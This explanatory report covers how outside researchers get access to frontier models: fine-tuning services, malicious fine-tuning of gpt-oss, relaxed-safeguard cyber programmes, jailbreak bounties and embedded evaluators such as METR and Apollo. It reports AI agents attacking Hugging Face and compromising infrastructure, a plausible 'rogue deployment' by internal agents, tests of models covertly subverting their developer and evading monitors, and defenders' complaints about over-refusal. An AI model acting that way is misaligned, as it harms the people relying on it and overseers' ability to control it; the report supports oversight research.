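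| Developer | Most capable model customers can tune | Method | Who can start a job | Position against the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Supervised | Amazon customers, as of May 2026 | Predates ASL-3 protections |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models | Supervised | Recently active customers, until 6 January 2027 | Predates the first High model |
| OpenAI, through Microsoft | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Customers admitted to a private preview | Treated as High in biology and chemistry |
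| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Supervised | Any Google Cloud customer | Judged unlikely to reach any level |

### A university team tries to run one experiment

Suppose a university team wants to know whether harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals in biology. It writes a fixed set of questions that a well-behaved model should refuse and counts the refusals. It then tunes the model on something innocuous, such as customer-service conversations, and asks the same questions again. To do this properly, the team needs:

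- fine-tuning on data it chooses, in several amounts, so that it can see whether more tuning does more damage;
- permission to send hundreds of dangerous-looking questions, which would normally look like abuse;
- the classifier guards switched off, or a signal that shows when a guard and not the model stopped an answer;
- the same version of the model for long enough to repeat the work;
- the model's activations before and after tuning, if it wants to know why the refusals weakened.

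Researchers need control over the guards because a guard can hide the effect of fine-tuning. For example, a model might refuse 98% of 300 dangerous questions before tuning and 80% afterwards. Without a guard, the team would see a clear increase, from 6 answers to 60. If a guard caught 95% of those answers, the team could expect to see none or one before tuning and about three after. It might put that difference down to chance, even though the model had become ten times as likely to answer.

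Without a contract, the team could run its experiment by tuning Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon, if the service is still available. According to CallSphere, the reserved capacity needed to run the tuned model costs at least about $50 an hour. CallSphere also asserts that a tuned Claude will still refuse whatever violates Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, but that is what the team would be testing. Even a clear result would be about a model from 2024, and Anthropic has since changed both its training and its safeguards.

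OpenAI would turn away a university team unless the university was already an active fine-tuning customer. If it was, the team could fine-tune a GPT-4.1 model until early January and keep querying it afterwards. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but sometimes gives only two weeks for a preview. When it retires a base model, the fine-tuned versions are retired too, so other researchers can no longer check the result on the same model.

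The team would get furthest with Google, which would let it tune Gemini 3.8 Flash immediately. Asking the model dangerous questions would still put the team's account at risk. Google Cloud recently introduced labels that tie policy violations to individual users, so that Google need not act against a customer's entire project. A university that runs all its work in one project should probably talk to Google before the biologists start.

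The team could therefore answer its question for a small Gemini model, but not for Astra, Argon or a current Claude Opus, where weakened refusals would matter most. If it got into Microsoft's preview, it could try GPT-5, but only with reinforcement fine-tuning. It would then have to design a grader for the customer-service conversations, and a weaker result might reflect the grader more than the data.

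None of these offers includes activations or gradients, so the team could find out that refusals had weakened but not what had changed inside the model.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

The usual fallback is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The team could then meet every requirement on its list without asking permission. Nobody can retire its copy, so others could check the result at any time.

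The team would not need its own hardware. Google offers a paid service for tuning open models such as Llama 3.1, and customers can adjust either all the weights or a small subset of them, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. The team could compare the two methods. If refusals survive adapter tuning better than full tuning on several open models, this would be some reason to worry less about the commercial services, since Google's tuning of Gemini relies on adapters.

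Open models also trailed the best models by only about three months on average, according to an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. That figure is more than a year old and measures general ability. The gap could be wider or narrower in hacking or virology, the abilities that put a model above a threshold.

Findings about mechanisms carry over best from open models to closed ones. If harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in five open models from different developers, it probably does so in closed models trained by similar methods. It is useful to know how much data this takes, what warning signs appear in the activations and which repairs work before anyone tests them on a frontier model, and developers can also reuse the test.

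Measurements of a particular product carry over much less well. Researchers can't infer a fine-tuned Claude's refusal rate from a fine-tuned Llama's, because each company trains refusals in its own way and on its own data. They also can't use an open model to measure how well a company's classifiers would compensate for weakened refusals, because those classifiers are private. And an open model below the thresholds can't show how much damage a loss of refusals would do in a model above them, since a model that stops refusing is less dangerous if it knows little virology than if it could guide laboratory work.

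Developers could help without opening their best models. A company could run the university's published test on its own frontier model and report whether the open-weight finding held. Outsiders would have to trust the company's account, but the test would be one that outside researchers had designed.

### How OpenAI judged that it could release gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to accept whatever anyone later does with them, so OpenAI attacked its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published that month, describes the work.

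The researchers called the method malicious fine-tuning. They tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, assuming a capable attacker would do the same. For biology, they gathered tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string.

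The tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High in both areas. It may have exceeded the biology capabilities of other open-weight models, but only slightly. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The first comparison is stronger because it uses a fixed threshold. If the most dangerous version that a well-equipped laboratory can produce falls short of High, most attackers' versions probably will too. But the argument depends on OpenAI having tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Methods for doing this improve, and a developer that finds a better one next year can't take back weights it has already released.

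The comparison with other open models is more troubling. Any developer can reasonably ask how much one more release adds to a danger that already exists, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of small, defensible steps could therefore take open models past a threshold without anyone deciding to cross it.

The most capable closed models have since moved well beyond the study's reference point. OpenAI has treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity and declared Astra Critical, so an open model as capable as either would fail the first comparison even before any malicious tuning. Other developers have kept releasing open-weight models, and between August and November Google Cloud added GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash to its catalogue.

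OpenAI is removing o3, the study's reference point, from its API on 11 December 2026. After that, an outsider who wants to repeat the study can still download and train gpt-oss, but will have to rely on OpenAI's published scores for o3 instead of running it through the API.

### Studying internals without handing over the weights

A researcher can study a model's internals without having a copy of it. In a hosted white-box interface, the company runs the researcher's input or code on its own servers and sends back activations, gradients or a summary of them. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University in the United States, already provides this kind of access to open-weight models, running researchers' instructions for reading or altering a model's internal state.

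Commercial fine-tuning makes it hard to argue that closed developers cannot run outsiders' jobs on weights they keep private. A customer who fine-tunes Gemini 3.8 Flash changes how the model behaves without seeing its weights, and Google serves the result from its own machines. Returning activations would be a further step because it reveals more.

The serious objection is that the answers can reveal confidential details of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from log-probabilities alone, and activations reveal more. A company could limit the number of requests, return only averages, or let the researcher's code run on the full activations and check its output. Each of these would limit the research in some way. Averages would be enough for the university team, which mainly wants to compare a model before and after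 tuning, but close to useless for someone looking for a hidden trigger, who may not know in advance which numbers matter.

Researchers can avoid some of this by working on site, where they use the company's machines and leave with notes. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use for auditors: accounts that expire automatically, access only to what the task requires, logs of every file opened, visitor screening, escorts and rooms for reading documents. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit embedded evaluators, who work in this general way under agreements with the companies.

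For each research visit, the company has to spare people who know its systems, and the researcher has to move for weeks and accept conditions on publication. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every visit from scratch. That would help a small university group more than a government institute, which can afford lawyers.

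Secure enclaves are meant to greatly reduce the need for trust. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer's hardware that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner and can certify which program it is running. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads the test, and only the agreed result comes out. This also keeps the evaluator's test secret. A government institute with a secret set of questions about pathogens may not want to show them to an AI company, which could then train on them.

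OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tested the idea in 2024 in a proof of concept with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but this was far from a standing service. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on OpenMined's account, point out that enclaves still need all the parties to be online at the same time. They also think such privacy tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone relies on them at scale.

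Enclaves suit tests that both sides can write down beforehand. The university team's experiment would fit, because the enclave could tune the model on an agreed data set, ask it agreed questions, and release only the number of refusals. The team would get its result without seeing the weights or any dangerous answers. The company would still have to agree to run the experiment, and none of the three frameworks gives a university a way to request this.

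## Who can use a version with fewer safeguards?

Thousands of people can now use a frontier model with some safeguards relaxed, through programmes for those who defend computer systems. Researchers who want to study the model itself usually need an invitation or a contract.

### What the default safeguards hide

Either a classifier guard or the model's own refusals can block a request, and lifting the guard does not remove the refusals.

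Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test that shows how much safeguards can hide a model's capabilities. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the ten challenges of CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model tried each challenge five times under each set of safeguards. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The safeguards for the lowest tier of vetted access blocked 46, and the other four attempts succeeded. Those for the next tier blocked none, and the model completed 34.

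A researcher with an ordinary account would therefore have recorded a score of zero for a model that can succeed about two times in three. That result would show that the safeguards work against plain requests, but not how much harm a jailbreak could let through.

A model's own refusals matter as much as the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complete requests for advanced hacking help, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% for vetted users without them, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further for security work, completed 95%.

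A specialised model like this is still a poor way to measure the original. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some tasks as well as to refuse less, and it did worse than Sol on a test of finding and writing up vulnerabilities. A researcher comparing the two could not separate the effect of fewer refusals from that of the extra training. A helpful-only version of Sol would be a cleaner comparison.

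Biology has the same problem, since a vaccine laboratory and a would-be poisoner may ask about the same protein.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to vet partners by their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work. It said it might have to adjust its standard protections in some cases, such as safety testing. The vetting would compensate for the weaker safeguards, as in the trusted-user clause of Anthropic's policy.

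CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes two cybersecurity schemes that Anthropic started in April 2026. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most cyber-capable model family. The original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1.

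Anthropic releases the same model as Mythos 5.1 and, with different safeguards, as the public Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the earlier Fable 5 as a version of the Mythos class. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 and its other public models "block most cyber work". Running the same questions on both versions would be a good way to measure what the safeguards do, but Mythos also has some cyber safeguards, depending on the user's tier.

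Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the conditions as of the start of December. Penetration testing, which appears in the second tier, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
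| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Checks | Identity or business registration, description of the work, multi-factor authentication | Also background checks, organisation-controlled devices, limits on network traffic, evidence of offensive expertise | Also single sign-on, managed devices, proof of authority to test such systems, review with the US government |
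| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The first tier is fairly easy to enter. Individuals can apply with an ordinary paid subscription, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Help Net Security reports that they should also have a record of reporting vulnerabilities.

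Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. It makes an exception for organisations that were already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models. It also forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage.

Some applicants will fail. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in its October edition, gives several grounds for refusal:

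- the organisation's main business falls outside defence;
- Anthropic can't confirm who the organisation is or what it does;
- the laws or conditions where it operates create a risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel access to them;
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

A rejected applicant can still use the public models and reapply after seven days. Anthropic may later narrow or withdraw access it has granted if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

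Universities can apply, but Help Net Security describes eligible applicants as security teams that protect systems they own or maintain. That fits a university's computer security office better than its AI laboratory. Standard approval covers work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug hunting.

A university team measuring Claude's hacking ability on its own test network might still qualify. With Defense Access, the safeguards would block most attempts at the harder tasks, as they did in Anthropic's benchmark. Red Team Access would remove that obstacle, but it is meant for teams whose core work is offensive security, and Anthropic asks them for evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. A team studying whether Claude deceives its users, or how readily it explains virology, would gain very little from any tier, because the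 programme relaxes the safeguards for security work.

Anthropic's other initiatives in this area are also for defenders. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) announced a programme that gives operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks access to its models, along with on-site engineers. It also began offering open-source projects free, regular vulnerability scans. The scans should help the projects, but maintainers learn hardly anything about Claude from a list of flaws in their software.

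### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began as a limited pilot. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, TestingCatalog reported that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's June help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, describes three levels of access: the standard GPT-5.5, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialists such as penetration testers.

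In August OpenAI reorganised the vetted levels into two tiers of Daybreak, its range of security products. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models and is meant for advanced security assessments. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI notes that a few individuals have access to Red as an exception.

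Blue does less on the stronger models. According to OpenAI's help page at the end of November, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra it does so only for users whose organisation also holds Red, and on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra it doesn't reduce refusals at all. An independent defender with Blue therefore uses Astra, the model OpenAI designated Critical, with the same safeguards as the general public.

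OpenAI had led defenders to expect more access. When it announced Astra's release, it said the advanced cyber features would become available through Blue after an initial test. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the first "alpha testers" included people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, the US government, and companies in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Three months later, only people in organisations with Red approval could use the features through Blue.

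The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI verifies the organisation's security set-up and accepts requests only from approved network addresses. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. It also reports OpenAI's statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak as a whole.

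OpenAI assesses applicants on their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals must be adults and, since September, must protect their accounts with hardware security keys. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI's agreement for organisations lets the company suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. A customer that breaks the terms must also cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies that can't legally accept that clause are exempt from it. A private university's lawyers may well hesitate to accept these terms.

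The agreement permits "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse explicitly allows educational and research uses. An academic's malware research could easily fall within these terms. The terms neither list research on the model's own behaviour as an approved use nor specifically prohibit it.

GPT-6 Cyber shows why the omission matters. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as finding exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". The Vanguard USA reports that the model's training included a simulation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Whether it stays within scope is one of the most important safety questions about such a model. To check, outsiders would have to qualify as security customers at the highest level or persuade OpenAI to appoint them as testers.

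Google's Fairwind Program, through which vetted security experts got Argon early, also favours defenders.

### Biology by invitation

Anthropic's current policy sets no criteria for exemptions from its classifier guards, so a biologist who reads it cannot tell whether to apply or what they would need to prove.

To judge how dangerous ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were, OpenAI gave a panel of biologists helpful-only versions, which refuse nothing, and invited them to try out biological scenarios of their own from start to finish. The biologists then scored how much the model helped an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could move a motivated beginner materially closer to carrying out such a scenario.

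This was safety research, and the experts had the deeper access it requires. However, OpenAI chose the experts, collected their answers through surveys and summarised the results in its own system cards. Experts can also misjudge what a beginner would find difficult, so their scores can't replace a trial with beginners.

### Government institutes and private evaluators

Government institutes test models before release under agreements with the developers, sometimes with the classifier guards switched off. They also test the guards. They found a range of vulnerabilities in Anthropic's guards before and after release, and the company used the findings to strengthen the system.

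Access through the national institutes is the route most clearly open to people who study safety. The institutes exist to find out what a model can do and how its protections fail, and they have no product to defend with it. This route is also the narrowest, because each country has one institute, its staff decide what to study, and a university can take part only if the institute brings it in.

OpenAI offers a separate form of trusted access to government agencies that simply want to use the models, but only for approved defensive work that supports a government mission or validated infrastructure.

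Private evaluators have sometimes had similar access, as they did with GPT-5. OpenAI also agreed to keep none of their data "where needed", which it doesn't do by default for Daybreak customers. Evaluators may need that arrangement to keep their test questions secret from the developer. Without a record of what these outsiders ask, OpenAI would have to rely more on having chosen them well.

When OpenAI promised outside testing of Astra, it didn't invite applications.

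### Bug bounties

Bug bounties for jailbreaks are the route most open to researchers without connections, though the company must still accept each applicant. Participants try to get forbidden answers out of a system whose safeguards stay on, and they don't see the model's internals.

Testing a model with its safeguards on gives participants good evidence about the safeguards but patchy evidence about the model. If a participant finds a trick that gets ten dangerous answers past the safeguards, those answers show some of what the model knows, but only on questions where the trick worked. The participant can't ask the same questions with the safeguards off to find out what share of the model's dangerous knowledge they block.

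Successful attacks also stop working quickly. Under its 2024 plans, Anthropic would patch a weakness found through the bounty, retrain its classifiers and test them against the new attack. If it could not patch the weakness at once, it would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce its restrictions. These fixes make users safer, but another researcher who tries to repeat the attack a month later will probably fail.

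Anthropic's access programme is also open to "bug bounty hunters", meaning people who use Claude to look for flaws in other companies' software. People who look for flaws in Claude's own safeguards need the jailbreak bounty instead.

### Complaints and replies

Security professionals have complained about the safeguards since at least April 2026, when Anthropic introduced new cyber blocks with Claude Opus 4.7. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes running into them in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The post argues that AI agents greatly speed up testing an organisation's defences, and it objects that Mythos was available only to companies Anthropic had hand-picked. By August, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new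 model* (2026).

Anthropic relaxes some safeguards for people it has verified. Claude blocked the security blogger at AppSec Santa (2026) one morning, and Anthropic approved the blogger for its Cyber Verification Program that afternoon. The blogger thought the system had worked. The safeguards had no information about the user at first, but accounted for identity after the check. This is one person's experience from the programme's first weeks, and Anthropic now warns of longer waits for Red Team Access. It also says that approved users may still be blocked from permitted work, and that it is trying to reduce these errors.

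Security researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, and it had completed only 57.3% of requests in the company's test. OpenAI responded by training a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95%. Organisations with Red access got this improvement, but the completion rate for people with Blue access stayed at about 2% on the same test.

That gap has led to a more serious complaint. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. They have a point about the refusals, since a criminal with a downloaded model doesn't need anyone's approval. How much this hurts them depends on how good the open models are at hacking. If those models are well behind GPT-6 Sol, a defender with a cautious version of it may still be better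 off than an attacker with an unrestricted open model, at least for finding and fixing flaws. The disadvantage is greatest in work that requires building a real exploit, where Blue users still meet the most refusals.

The companies' choices also affect competition. Axios observes that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now compete on access to models as well. A firm that Anthropic or OpenAI turns down may lose business to an approved rival. The US government also takes part in reviews for Anthropic's top tier, which could make it harder for foreign firms to get in, but Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations abroad.

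A rejected security firm can gather better evidence and apply again. Safety researchers have a harder time because the applications don't cover their kind of work. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their security work, and OpenAI may ask which defensive workflows they want to support. Researchers who want to test whether the model hides its abilities from evaluators can't answer either question by describing that project.

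## Can outsiders study models that are used only inside the company?

A few outsiders can study these models, by invitation. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access that its own risk assessors have, and in November OpenAI agreed to narrower assessments by four organisations. Other outsiders learn about unreleased models only from what the companies and these assessors publish.

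### Why this matters most at the highest thresholds

The thresholds for automated research concern work inside the company. A model that reaches one may write the code and run the experiments that produce its successor, even if no customer ever uses it. Withholding the model from customers stops them from misusing it, but doesn't help if the model sabotages its developer's work or speeds up research so much that safeguards can't keep up. Keeping the model private also leaves outside researchers without a product to test.

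Anthropic already relies heavily on such models. In its November assessment, METR identified three unreleased ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had reported half that gain. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, so they probably show the direction of change more reliably than its size. METR's estimate is far lower: it puts the company's overall pace at about twice the earlier rate.

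The scores of the internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view.

Internal agents can also behave quite differently from the public product. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production set-up, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A researcher could therefore test ChatGPT thoroughly and learn little about how OpenAI's agents behave in the company's own systems.

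METR's first Frontier Risk Report examined that question at four companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

### Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company gives outsiders access. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but believes it can't publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

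Reuters describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their work, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. Those in the third also get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to the second tier's.

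METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, while UA.News lists them as material that Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. Both could be true, since someone who works among Anthropic's researchers for months will probably pick up some details of the architecture. A risk assessor loses rather little without customer data or privileged information. Not knowing the architecture could matter more, for example if a new design let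 a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read.

Redactions work roughly as follows. METR writes an assessment of Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic can't veto the findings, but it can require METR to remove details that fall into narrowly defined categories. METR can then say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the material itself. For instance, if METR found that a training method encouraged deception, Anthropic might be able to remove a technical detail of the method, but readers would still learn about the deception and that some of the evidence was withheld.

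Anthropic reached these terms after a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms include much of what METR proposed.

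Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat flattering to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its supervisor or dismiss the inspectors, whereas Anthropic selected METR and didn't have to select anyone.

### SecureBio and Faculty

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, though Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic's case for secrecy is strongest in this field, because a detailed account of the information a model can give about pathogens could itself be dangerous. But Anthropic could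 use the same approval requirement to withhold an embarrassing conclusion.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. In October, Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

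Faculty's independence is open to question. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's October post also requires independence and excludes evaluators who hold equity in the company. Accenture would probably struggle to qualify as an external reviewer under section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy, which bars organisations with a financial interest in the company.

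Anthropic is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which has practical experience of what a badly contained model can do because OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). The first round concentrates on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so it concerns models that the public can't access.

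| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Length and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Six people for four months; two public reports |
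| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Six weeks; about eight more intended for early 2027 |
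| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not further defined | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo will test four claims that thezvi quotes from OpenAI's post: training did not reward subversion, strong tests don't bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the safeguards could detect the reasoning behind it. The fourth claim supports the third, because finding no attempts during internal use is weak evidence if the safeguards could have missed a scheming model's reasoning.

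OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's task is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for alignment assessments, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. Still, examining one very large training run is a sensible place to start, since a model can learn bad behavior there that OpenAI's existing tests miss.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability. Its agreement comes closest to the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues put at the top of their scale, but it also least resembles an audit. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

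### What OpenAI's assessors may report

According to thezvi, Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public. If OpenAI's alignment tests worked well on a released model but failed on a stronger unreleased one, Transluce could tell OpenAI about the failure. The public would learn only about the first result, even though outsiders most need information about the stronger model.

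Apollo has more freedom. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for part of a training run, Apollo could look for the gap in the records. If the records were incomplete, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

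The attestation rule has a legitimate purpose, because people misremember and an assessor shouldn't publish rumors as fact. But it also lets the company judge testimony about itself. Apollo's right to report a refusal therefore matters, because a series of refusals would be informative even without the details.

### Altman's pledge and the critics

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators with "employee-like access". OpenAI's November announcement linked the assessments to the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but clearly fall short of the pledge, because they are short pilots with restricted conversations and no access to the company's Slack.

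Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made similar objections in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thought only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that interviews matter because staff can tell outsiders what they have missed. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

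Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside teams, and that it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

The scope of the assessments has also shrunk since September. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document, published ten days after Altman's pledge, in which OpenAI asked assessors to check its safety cases for training, internal deployment and release, including whether teams had followed the conditions in them. thezvi points out that none of the four November assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. Even if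 assessors find no misbehaviour in a model, they can't tell the public whether the company broke its rules in building it.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn are among the harshest critics of the November terms. They had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, and thezvi says they were ostensibly fired for some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. All three see the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised employee-like access.

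The researchers' point about the structure doesn't depend on whether the dismissals were justified. Outsiders lack the evidence to decide that, and former employees with a grievance are not neutral. But employees who consider approaching an assessor now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over what they shared, and that Apollo would have to tell OpenAI about the approach unless the company has approved them. thezvi thinks this may discourage people from speaking, and the effect would probably be strongest for those with the most damaging information.

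OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

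That answer is partly convincing, because standards are unsettled and OpenAI has no obvious model for how four outside teams should work in its offices. But Anthropic had agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier, so OpenAI did have one example to follow. The right to request an interview also doesn't ensure confidentiality, because OpenAI learns from the request whom the assessor wants to hear from.

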